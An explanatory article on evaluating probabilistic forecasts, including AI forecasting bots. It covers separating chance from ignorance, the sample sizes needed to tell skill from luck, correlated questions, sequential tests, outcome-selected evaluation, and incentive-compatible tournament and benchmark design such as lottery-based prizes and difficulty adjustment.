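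They prove that if the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, its variance estimates are correct on average across cases it treats alike. The estimates also limit how far q can be from the forecast. If the estimated variance is V, q is more than √(V ÷ β) from the forecast in at most a share β of such cases. With a variance of 0.0005, for instance, q is within 0.1 of the forecast in at least 95% of cases. For the appeals, the 95% limit is 0.89, which is too wide to rule out any value of q.

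For yes-or-no questions, the researchers also have a version that doesn't require a calibrated model, because it uses a separate set of pairs to widen the limits. The guarantee holds on average across new cases, not for any particular case. Their illustration used a million pairs.

The experiment tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version added extra labels and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual squared error, summed over all the labels.

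| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, an existing single-network method | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Training on pairs made the error estimates far better without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task, where both SNGP models scored 94.9%. The eight networks' error estimate, based on how much they disagreed, stayed at 0.014 while their actual error nearly tripled.

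In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. They scored the model's confidence in an answer by dividing the answer's original probability by its probability after the model had been shown that answer. If the model is calibrated, the share of such answers that are false is at most 1 minus this score. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, "That's an even number" got a confidence of 0.53, close to the chance that a random digit is even. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But a few garbled answers got scores of 10,000 or more, which would be impossible for a calibrated model.

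### What more than two draws add

Two draws per case reveal the average and variance of q, but not its full distribution. Suppose 80% of appeals have a 0.8 chance of success and 20% have a 0.3 chance. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, the same as if half had a 0.5 chance and half had a 0.9 chance. A third independent panel would distinguish the two mixtures, but it would take many cases, because all three panels would side with the appellant in 41.5% of cases under the first mixture and 42.7% under the second.

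Ahdritz and colleagues call a model *higher-order calibrated* if its stated mixtures of q match the actual values of q among the cases given each mixture. For example, among all the cases for which it says "half 0.5, half 0.9", half must have a q of 0.5 and half a q of 0.9. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is right on average over the cases given the same mixture, whatever the real distribution looks like.

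Their simplest method starts with an ordinary model, groups the cases that get similar forecasts, and collects several labels for each case in a calibration set. For a new case, it reports the mixture of label shares in that case's group. Two labels per case are enough for the Brier version of the split, since the two mixtures of appeals above have the same Brier floor of 0.17. The entropy version needs more labels because the mixtures' average entropies differ (0.509 and 0.522).

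On the same labelled photographs, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per picture, with a clear gain beyond two. The pictures with the most epistemic uncertainty were mainly unusual, such as close crops and odd angles, but people could still identify them easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that the labellers disagreed about.

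### Where second draws can come from

Some tasks allow several draws for the same case. Several people can label the same picture, several judges can rule on the same file, and a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can query the large model as often as needed. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used for health outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

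An evaluator can use substitutes for repeated outcomes of a one-off event, but each requires an assumption. Bengs and colleagues note that most machine learning already treats the outcomes of similar cases as repeated draws from one case. Any real differences between those cases then look like chance, as with the paired appeals in the previous section.

Simulations can supply any number of draws, but the draws come from the simulator, not the real world. If it models every close election as a coin flip, a model trained on its output will learn that no poll could help predict the winner. Opinions from several experts are draws from the range of expert opinion. A model needs such draws to predict how doctors will label a scan, but ten pundits' views on one election don't show how its outcome would vary if it were rerun.

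The evaluator also has to decide what stays the same between draws. In one of Johnson and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by copying experts. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the unsafe patch in the same place, so the model could learn that the experts knew its location. When the model couldn't see the patch, the method rejected routes across the lake and chose a safe way round. If the patch had moved between demonstrations, its location would have looked random.

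An appeal raises the same question. Uncertainty about who the judges are counts as chance if the second hearing has newly drawn judges, and as ignorance if it has the same ones.

### Does more data remove epistemic uncertainty?

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *JUCAL* but admit that the boundary between the two can change, for example when a model that predicts house sales is also given each house's location.

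In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover everything researchers use them for. "Aleatoric" may mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty the model currently expects to be irreducible, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and these can all differ. The mutual-information term only estimates how much additional data would help, and the paper shows that this estimate can be far off even in very simple models.

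They would instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss that someone expects from the action that looks best to them. The reducible part is how much new data is expected to lower that loss. Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of frost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and covering a dollar's worth of crop costs 80 cents. Leaving it uncovered has an expected loss of 70 cents. A forecast that revealed the true chance would let the farmer cover the crop only when that chance is 0.9, which lowers the expected loss to 65 cents. If covering cost 40 cents, the farmer would cover the crop either way, so the forecast would not lower the expected loss.

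This makes uncertainty more useful for decisions, but it leaves no single amount of ignorance to report, because the reducible part depends on the decision, the data the person plans to collect and how they learn from it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes a different replacement, which keeps variance and entropy terms for uncertainty and adds a bias term for how far the model is from reality.

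Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition. The proof uses an example with two regions, which we can picture as an old court and a new one. Rulings in the old court are coin flips. In the new court every ruling goes the same way, but nobody knows which, and the two directions are equally likely. An AI has data only from the old court and must forecast a ruling in the new one.

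The AI should say 50%. Someone who knew the new court's direction would have no uncertainty, so all of the AI's uncertainty is epistemic by the mutual-information measure. Yet a million more rulings from the old court wouldn't reduce it, so by the definition it isn't epistemic, even though one ruling from the new court would remove it.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different source of data would remove. In a noisier version of the example, the new court rules in its usual direction 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty then stays at 0.368 no matter how much data the AI has from the old court, but ten rulings from the new court would bring it below 0.007.

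A small overlap between the sources doesn't help much. If one in 10,000 rulings in the AI's data comes from the new court, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains, on average, after 7,800 rulings.

New data can even increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and the AI must forecast the second. Knowing the first result wouldn't help, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric with respect to the first coin. The AI then learns that the coins match. Its forecast is still 50%, but the first result would now reveal the second, so all of the uncertainty has become epistemic.

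Young argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can get. One could object that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same, but in Young's view this concedes the point. Many systems also respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, which would be useless in the court example. Young credits earlier writers with distinguishing the source of uncertainty from its reducibility, and adds a proof that the standard measure and definition can't both hold.

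### Disagreement among models

Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several copies of a model with different random starting values, called an *ensemble*, and measuring how much the copies disagree. Heiss and colleagues compare this to asking several doctors. If they all say they can't tell, the case may be ambiguous, but if they give contradictory diagnoses, at least one of them lacks knowledge.

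But the copies can all lack the same knowledge. In the two-court example, the best forecast for the new court is 50%, so copies that learn to give the best forecast all forecast 50%. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks in the noisier version. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

Disagreement can also be too high. When a model has more adjustable parameters than data points, many combinations of parameter values fit the data perfectly, and each copy ends up at one near its starting point. For such linear models, Young proves that doubling the size of the random starting values quadruples the variance of the copies' predictions, even though the data and the real uncertainty haven't changed. Both results describe extreme cases, and practical ensembles fall between them. But Heiss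 and colleagues agree that the amount of disagreement depends on settings such as the learning rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

Heiss and colleagues' remedy uses two adjustments. One makes every copy more or less confident, and the other stretches or shrinks the differences between copies. They choose both to minimise log loss on held-out cases. On text-classification tasks, this cut the combined forecasts' log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, but single outcomes still can't confirm that the split between chance and ignorance is right. The method also requires some disagreement between copies. If every copy forecasts exactly 50% for the new court, stretching the differences leaves them all at 50%.

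## How many outcomes it takes to tell skill from luck

A handful of outcomes is rarely enough to show which forecaster is better. In baseball's 2019 World Series, the Washington Nationals won four of the seven games. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists the chances that several forecasters gave the Nationals in each game, including an imaginary fan who never went below 60%. The fan's average Brier score comes to 0.274, better than the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight (0.302) and the betting odds (0.295). A forecast of 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

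### How long a lucky streak can last

Suppose the two forecasters from the running example face many independent events, each with a 70% chance. As before, the one who says 0.95 gains 0.0875 on the other when an event happens and loses 0.4125 when it doesn't. If a share f of the events fail to happen, the overconfident forecaster leads when

0.0875(1 − f) > 0.4125f,

which means when f is below 17.5%. On average 30% fail. Over ten questions, the overconfident forecaster therefore needs at most one failure, and the chance of that is 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 15%.

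| Number of questions | Chance that 0.95 beats 0.7 | Chance that 0.75 beats 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 11% | 42% |
| 50 | 2% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 30% |

The chances fall unevenly because failures come in whole numbers. One failure puts the forecaster who says 0.95 behind after five questions but not after six, so that forecaster's chance of leading jumps from 17% to 42%.

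Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, give the general rule for how often events must happen for the overconfident forecaster to lead. Under the Brier score, the frequency must exceed the midpoint of the two reports, here 0.825. Under the log score, it must exceed 0.854, which cuts the overconfident forecaster's chance of leading over 20 questions from 11% to 4%.

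Exaggeration near certainty is harder to catch. If the true probability is 0.95, a forecaster who says 0.99 has a 28% chance of getting a better Brier score over 50 questions than one who says 0.95. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, cites a simulation in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

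### How many questions a test needs

When one forecaster is ahead of another, the evaluator doesn't know q and has to check whether luck could explain the lead. The usual test divides the average difference in scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real gap, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

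Suppose one forecaster correctly says q and the other says p. On each question, the difference in their Brier scores is

(p − y)² − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average difference is (p − q)², as shown earlier. The difference shifts by 2(p − q) depending on the outcome, so its variance is 4(p − q)²q(1 − q). For 80% power, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for the number of questions, n, gives approximately

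n = 7.85 × 4q(1 − q) ÷ (p − q)²,

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding.

An evaluator needs about 105 questions to detect that a forecast of 0.95 is worse than one of 0.7, and about 2,600 to detect that 0.75 is worse. A small exaggeration changes the average score very little, and each time the gap between the two probabilities halves, the evaluator needs four times as many questions.

When neither forecaster is right, the formula uses the distance between q and m, the midpoint of their reports: 7.85 × q(1 − q) ÷ (m − q)². If one says 0.6, the other says 0.9 and q is 0.7, the evaluator needs about 660 questions. If they say 0.65 and 0.75 instead, their expected scores are equal, so no number of questions will separate them.

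### Use the same questions

The figure of 105 applies only if both forecasters answer the same questions. Subtracting one score from the other on each question then cancels much of the luck, because an unlikely outcome worsens both scores. If each forecaster answers a separate set of questions, the luck in the two scores adds up, and the evaluator needs about 410 questions per forecaster to tell 0.95 from 0.7, and about 108,000 to tell 0.75 from 0.7. Even those numbers hold only if every question has the same q, and in practice one set is usually harder than the other.

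Lu reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 on Metaculus questions and compares it with 0.149 for a human crowd in an earlier study. The crowd answered different questions, so o3's lower score could reflect easier questions. Lu acknowledges that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable and says only that the models "ostensibly" beat the crowd.

To judge whether the gap between two systems' scores is luck, readers need both systems' scores on each question, or at least the standard error of the difference. A separate standard error for each system isn't enough. Lu reports 0.135 for o3 and 0.154 for GPT-4.1, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.014. If those errors were independent, the gap of 0.019 would have a standard error of 0.017 and be far from significant. But the two models answered largely the same questions, so the standard error of the paired differences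 could be much smaller.

### Ten questions about one election

Outcomes that share a cause carry less information than independent ones. Imagine ten questions about whether a party will win particular seats in one election. The party has a 90% chance of winning each seat on a good night and a 50% chance on a bad one. Good and bad nights are equally likely, so its chance of winning each seat before the election is 70%.

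The forecaster who says 0.95 for every seat now has a 37% chance of beating the one who says 0.7, compared with 15% for ten independent questions. If a single swing decided all ten seats, the chance would be 70%, the same as for one question.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. In this election ρ is 0.19, so ten seats count as 3.7 independent questions. A hundred seats would count as only five, and no number of seats could count as more than 5.25. Adding seats can even help the wrong forecaster. With a hundred of them, the overconfident forecaster wins on almost every good night and loses on every bad one, so the chance of leading rises to about 50%. To get the equivalent of 105 independent questions, the evaluator needs about 29 elections with ten seats each.

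Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole clusters. Suppose 300 questions come from 30 elections, ten from each. A computer draws 30 elections at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average paired difference across all their questions. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Resampling individual questions would give an interval that is too narrow. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, because with only one election every draw would be identical and the interval would have zero width.

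Someone has to decide which questions form a cluster, and elections are an easy case. Questions about an American strike on Iran by February, by March and by the end of the year belong in one cluster. So do weekly forecasts of the same event, and so do ten economic questions that all depend on one interest-rate decision.

### Many contestants

The more systems an evaluator compares, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck. Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 173 AI forecasting bots. If all 173 were exactly as skilled as a benchmark and each was tested against it at the 5% level, about nine would appear better or worse than the benchmark by luck.

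The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 173 tests, each result must then be significant at the 0.03% level. Telling 0.95 from 0.7 now takes about 270 questions instead of 105, a modest increase for so many comparisons. The number of tests should include every comparison anyone tried, such as those using other scores, other prompts or subsets of the questions, not just those in the final report.

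A less strict approach limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. This suits a search for promising systems, where one mistaken pick does little harm.

Evaluators can also choose the forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on questions only bots answered, then compared them, as a team, with professional human forecasters on 99 other questions. Some of those bots may have made the team by luck, but that earlier luck couldn't affect the team's score on the new questions.

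### Checking results as they arrive

Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant makes false alarms more likely with an ordinary test, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Evaluators are tempted to do this because forecasting results arrive a few at a time. Henzi and Ziegel simulated two equally good forecasters on 600 questions, using a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 questions and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate was 12%. With more checks, it reached 15%.

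The same thing happens less visibly when a developer tries a method on a small batch of questions and continues only if the results look promising.

Henzi and Ziegel's remedy works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the forecaster who says 0.95 is at least as good as the one who says 0.7. By the Brier score, the claim is true only if the event has a chance of at least 0.825. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.7 ÷ 0.825, or 0.85, each time the event happens, and by 0.3 ÷ 0.175, or 1.71, each time it doesn't. If the claim is true, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every question and reject the claim once it reaches $20. If the true chance is 0.7, this takes roughly 70 questions on average, though an unlucky run can take far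 longer.

In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a test that lets you look at the results at any time generally detected real differences less often than an ordinary test with a sample size fixed in advance. The first test also loses power when new forecasts are due before old ones resolve, as happens in most AI forecasting tournaments, which have dozens of questions open at once.

Their test has another limitation when the forecasts vary from question to question. It tests the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on *every* question, so rejecting the claim shows only that the other is sometimes better. Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference between the forecasters' scores so far. After each outcome they calculate an interval, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average at that point. The method doesn't assume that outcomes are independent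 or that either forecaster's skill stays constant, but the main version requires a score with upper and lower limits, such as the Brier score.

One test compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with the Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but the confidence interval for the difference ruled out a tie only from about the 10,000th game onwards. Both forecasters were competent and usually gave similar probabilities, so each game gave little evidence about which was better.

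The betting argument also applies to real bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If Kalshi's prices had matched the true chances, any strategy that started with $35 and added no more money would have had at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of ever reaching $2 million. If the account is accurate, the result is strong evidence of an edge, but traders who lost their $35 are less likely to talk about it. If 10,000 people had tried, there could have been up to a one-in-six chance that at least one of them would reach $2 million by luck alone.

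### Judging only the dramatic events

A large sample doesn't help if the evaluator chose it based on the outcomes. In the running example, if the evaluator keeps only the events that occurred, the forecaster who says 0.95 wins on every one, however many there are. Scoring a live test too early has the same fault, as shown earlier.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that public debate usually judges forecasts only when a disaster has happened. Under that rule, a forecaster's safest strategy is to predict disaster every time. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press treated economists who had predicted it as unusually skilled, and few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed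 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable one. The perfect forecaster and the "extremist" both know the predictable part, but the perfect forecaster forecasts exactly that value, while the extremist always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
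|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

When an outcome is extreme, it is usually partly because the unpredictable part was large. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

Evaluators who care about extreme events can select cases using only what was known when the forecasts were made. Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods of warning about heavy rain on every day when at least one method gave it a chance of 50% or more, so their sample included false alarms as well as hits. Evaluators can also keep every case and use one of the weighted scores described earlier.

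### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments show how hard it is to rank two strong forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 94% of the time.

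Metaculus bases its points on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 0.702 instead of 0.700.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
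| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is derived from the gap and the p-value. It is compatible with a real lead of six points for either side, so the result shows neither that the professionals were better nor that the teams were equal. Metaculus likewise warned readers not to mistake the spring result for a tie. To claim equality, an evaluator should decide in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of five points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail.

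Larger gaps take fewer questions to detect. In the second quarter of 2025 the two teams shared only 93 questions, but the professionals led by 20 points and the p-value was 0.00001. The spring tournament had 99 shared questions, and the difference between the teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. A tournament like that can reliably detect a gap of about five points. Metaculus would need about 38,000 questions to detect a true gap of 0.26 points.

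Counting wins would have led to a different conclusion. In spring the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance of winning each one. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were close.

The spring interval comes from a test that treats the questions as independent. But they all concerned events within a few months, and if several depended on the same news, the real interval is wider.

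The contest was also between teams. In summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The near-equal result therefore applies to the combined forecasts of carefully selected bots, and is weaker evidence about any one system. It does fit the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on ForecastBench.

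The bots' improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer than the current order of the teams. The gap shrank by almost 19 points, and the two intervals are far apart. The change from spring to summer was one point, with a p-value of 0.784, so it doesn't indicate whether the bots are still catching up.

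## Building rankings that do not reward extreme bets

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when a forecaster wants the best expected score. But in a contest with one prize, the forecaster wants the best chance of finishing first, which an honest report may not give. Many forecasting tournaments work this way, as do the leaderboards where AI developers compete.

### When only first place counts

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) starts with two people competing to forecast one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she gets the better Brier score only when the event doesn't happen, so she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 91%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 80%. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0121, but she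 has no reason to avoid this because the competition rewards only winning.

Asking more questions doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate when there are many contestants. Suppose 100 rivals all correctly say 0.7 on ten independent questions. Someone who also says 0.7 ties with them and has about a 1% chance of winning the tie-break. By the earlier calculation, someone who says 0.95 every time wins outright 15% of the time, and someone who says 0.75 every time wins 38% of the time. Over 100 questions, saying 0.75 still wins 30% of the time.

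People do exploit this. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year on American college basketball. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told the site that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

Valuations have the same problem, though the best lie is less extreme. Suppose three valuers know that a house is equally likely to sell for any price from $300,000 to $500,000. If they all say $400,000, each has a one-in-three chance of being closest. If one says $399,000 instead, that valuer's chance rises to almost half, whereas saying $300,000 would reduce it to a quarter.

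Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But better ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average, and they can use honest reports. Gamed reports are also a poor guide to which forecaster to trust next time.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

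A selection rule is *strictly incentive compatible* if honesty always gives a strictly better chance of winning than any other report. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule meets this standard, so a cleverer deterministic formula for picking the winner can't solve the problem.

The reason is simple for one yes-or-no event. Once the other reports are fixed, a forecaster's own report can lead to only four results: winning whatever happens, winning only on a Yes, winning only on a No, or never winning. There are infinitely many probabilities to report, so some different reports must lead to the same result. A forecaster who believes one of them could give another and have exactly the same chance. More events allow more patterns of winning and losing, but still a finite number. (A rule that always gives the prize to the first person on the list gives nobody a reason to lie,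 but no reason to be honest either.)

Their solution is a lottery called ELF, in which better scores buy better odds:

1. Give each of the n contestants a chance of 1/n.
2. When the event resolves, score each report from 0 to 1 with a strictly proper rule. One minus the Brier score works.
3. Subtract the average score of the other contestants from each contestant's score, divide the difference by n, and add it to that contestant's chance.
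4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The chances always add up to 1. In the running example, where the event has a 70% chance, they are:

| Result | Score for saying 0.7 | Score for saying 0.95 | Chance that 0.7 wins | Chance that 0.95 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9100 | 0.9975 | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Event does not happen | 0.5100 | 0.0975 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| Average | 0.7900 | 0.7275 | 53.1% | 46.9% |

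If the best score won outright, the honest forecaster would win only 30% of the time and could raise this to 70% by saying 0.96. Under the lottery, saying 0.96 would lower the chance of winning from 53.1% to 49.7%.

The lottery rewards honest forecasts because it subtracts the rivals' average score from each forecaster's own. A forecaster can't change that average, so the best way to raise their chance of winning is to maximise their expected score. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but the total depends on the outcome, which can make it better to misreport. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and faces a rival who reports 0.7 would do best by reporting about 0.625.

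With this method, the most accurate forecaster often doesn't win the prize. Among n contestants, their chance is higher than anyone else's but never more than 2/n. If one contestant honestly says 0.7 and 99 others say 0.95, the honest one wins 1.06% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly incentive-compatible rule can choose the better forecaster more often without sometimes favouring the worse one. The method also requires a score with upper and lower limits, so it can't use the log score.

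When there are many questions, I-ELF runs a separate lottery on each one and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it picks the most accurate forecaster with near certainty, and it can also produce a full ranking. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if forecasters believe that the outcome of one question carries no information about the others. That wouldn't hold for ten seats in the same election.

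I-ELF can need a very large number of questions before the better forecaster reliably wins. Over 100 questions like the one in the table, the forecaster who says 0.7 beats the one who says 0.95 about 73% of the time under I-ELF, compared with 99.8% if the best average score wins. Raising I-ELF's figure to 95% takes nearly 700 questions. Against 99 rivals who all say 0.95, the forecaster who says 0.7 would need roughly 150,000 questions for an even chance of first place. A lottery therefore suits an organiser who mainly wants honest forecasts. Paying every entrant according to its score is better when the main aim is to identify the best system and the budget allows it.

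### Many entries from one developer

Developers can also improve their chance of finishing first by entering several versions of a system. In a contest on three court cases, a developer could submit eight versions, one for each combination of 0.95 and 0.05 forecasts. Whatever the courts decide, one version will have an average Brier score of 0.0025, and the developer can publicise that one.

This can distort a ranking even if nobody plans it. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck gives their average scores a standard deviation of 0.01. The top-ranked one will look about 0.015 better than it is. For comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language models' scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year.

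The lottery doesn't help here, because every entry starts with a chance of 1/n. A developer with ten of the 100 entries would start with a 10% chance, so the organiser would have to limit each developer to one entry.

ForecastBench accepts several entries from the same developer. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which shows early results on some of the questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only one was still above them in April, after more questions had resolved. One would expect such a drop if luck had helped some of the entries rank that high. By July, though, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, with entries from the company Torchcast in the top three places.

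An organiser can ask each developer to name one main entry before any results arrive, and can publish how many others the developer submitted. Retesting the winner on new questions also works.

### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

A developer might also top a ranking by answering easier questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, and the question's share includes luck, since each question has one outcome that affects every model's score. Even so, if two models answer different questions, their scores could easily fail to show which model is more skilled.

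The usual remedy is to compare each forecaster with a *reference forecast* on the same questions, such as a base rate, a constant 50% or a market price. A *skill score* gives the proportional improvement:

1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ reference's average score).

In the running example, a reference forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Against that reference, the forecaster who says 0.7 has a skill of 16%, and the one who says 0.95 has a skill of −9%. If the reference is instead a market forecast of 0.7, the first forecaster's skill drops to zero. A skill score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the reference.

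The evaluator should average the forecaster's scores and the reference's scores before dividing one by the other. Dividing question by question can reward exaggeration, because the reference's score depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the market says 90%. The market's Brier score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Dividing by that score makes an error on a Yes count 81 times as much as the same error on a No, so the forecaster gets the best expected ratio by reporting 99.5%. Subtracting the reference's score avoids this, because it shifts the forecaster's score by an amount the forecaster can't affect and leaves the weight of each error unchanged.

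Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, and the Peer score compares them with other forecasters. A Peer score depends on who else answered, so a good score is easier to get on questions that attract weak forecasters.

Market prices are a hard benchmark to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

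The price must come from about the same time as the forecast. Yang and colleagues found that some leading language models did better than Kalshi's prices long before an event resolved, but prices reflected late news faster and did better near the end. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours, when quick access to news mattered more than reasoning.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

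*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) began with a simpler design. It gave language models 1,000 questions and gave 200 of the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The shared questions made the comparison straightforward, and the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the best model's (p < 0.001).

ForecastBench took some questions from prediction platforms and generated others by applying templates to public data, such as whether a country would have more protests than the month before. Until a platform question resolved, ForecastBench scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast was 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 got the best possible score, 0, and a forecast of 0.95 got 0.0625. This keeps the luck of the outcome out of the score but makes it impossible to beat the crowd.

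A model that skipped a platform question received the crowd's forecast from the due date, so a weak model could have improved its score by leaving those questions blank. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find the rule too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by copying forecasts from the websites.

As new models arrived and answered new questions, raw scores stopped being comparable. ForecastBench now adjusts them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for question i:

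adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + average γ,

where γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty. The last term returns the result to roughly the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

For a market question, γᵢ is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7, a forecaster who also said 0.7 gets zero whatever happens, before the last term is added. One who said 0.95 gets −0.0875 if the event happens and +0.4125 if it doesn't (lower is better). The adjustment removes the luck that the forecaster shared with the market, but an extreme forecast can still beat the market on a single question.

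Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from forecasters' scores on them. Suppose model A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, where lower is better. Model B answers only the first and scores 0.05, while model C answers only the second and scores 0.20. B has the better raw score, but it beat A by 0.05 and C beat A by 0.10, so the adjusted ranking puts C first. Statisticians call this method a *two-way fixed effects* model, because it estimates one number for each forecaster and one for each question. It assumes a hard question is harder for everyone by the same amount. In this example, B and C can be compared only through A, which may have been unlucky on question 2.

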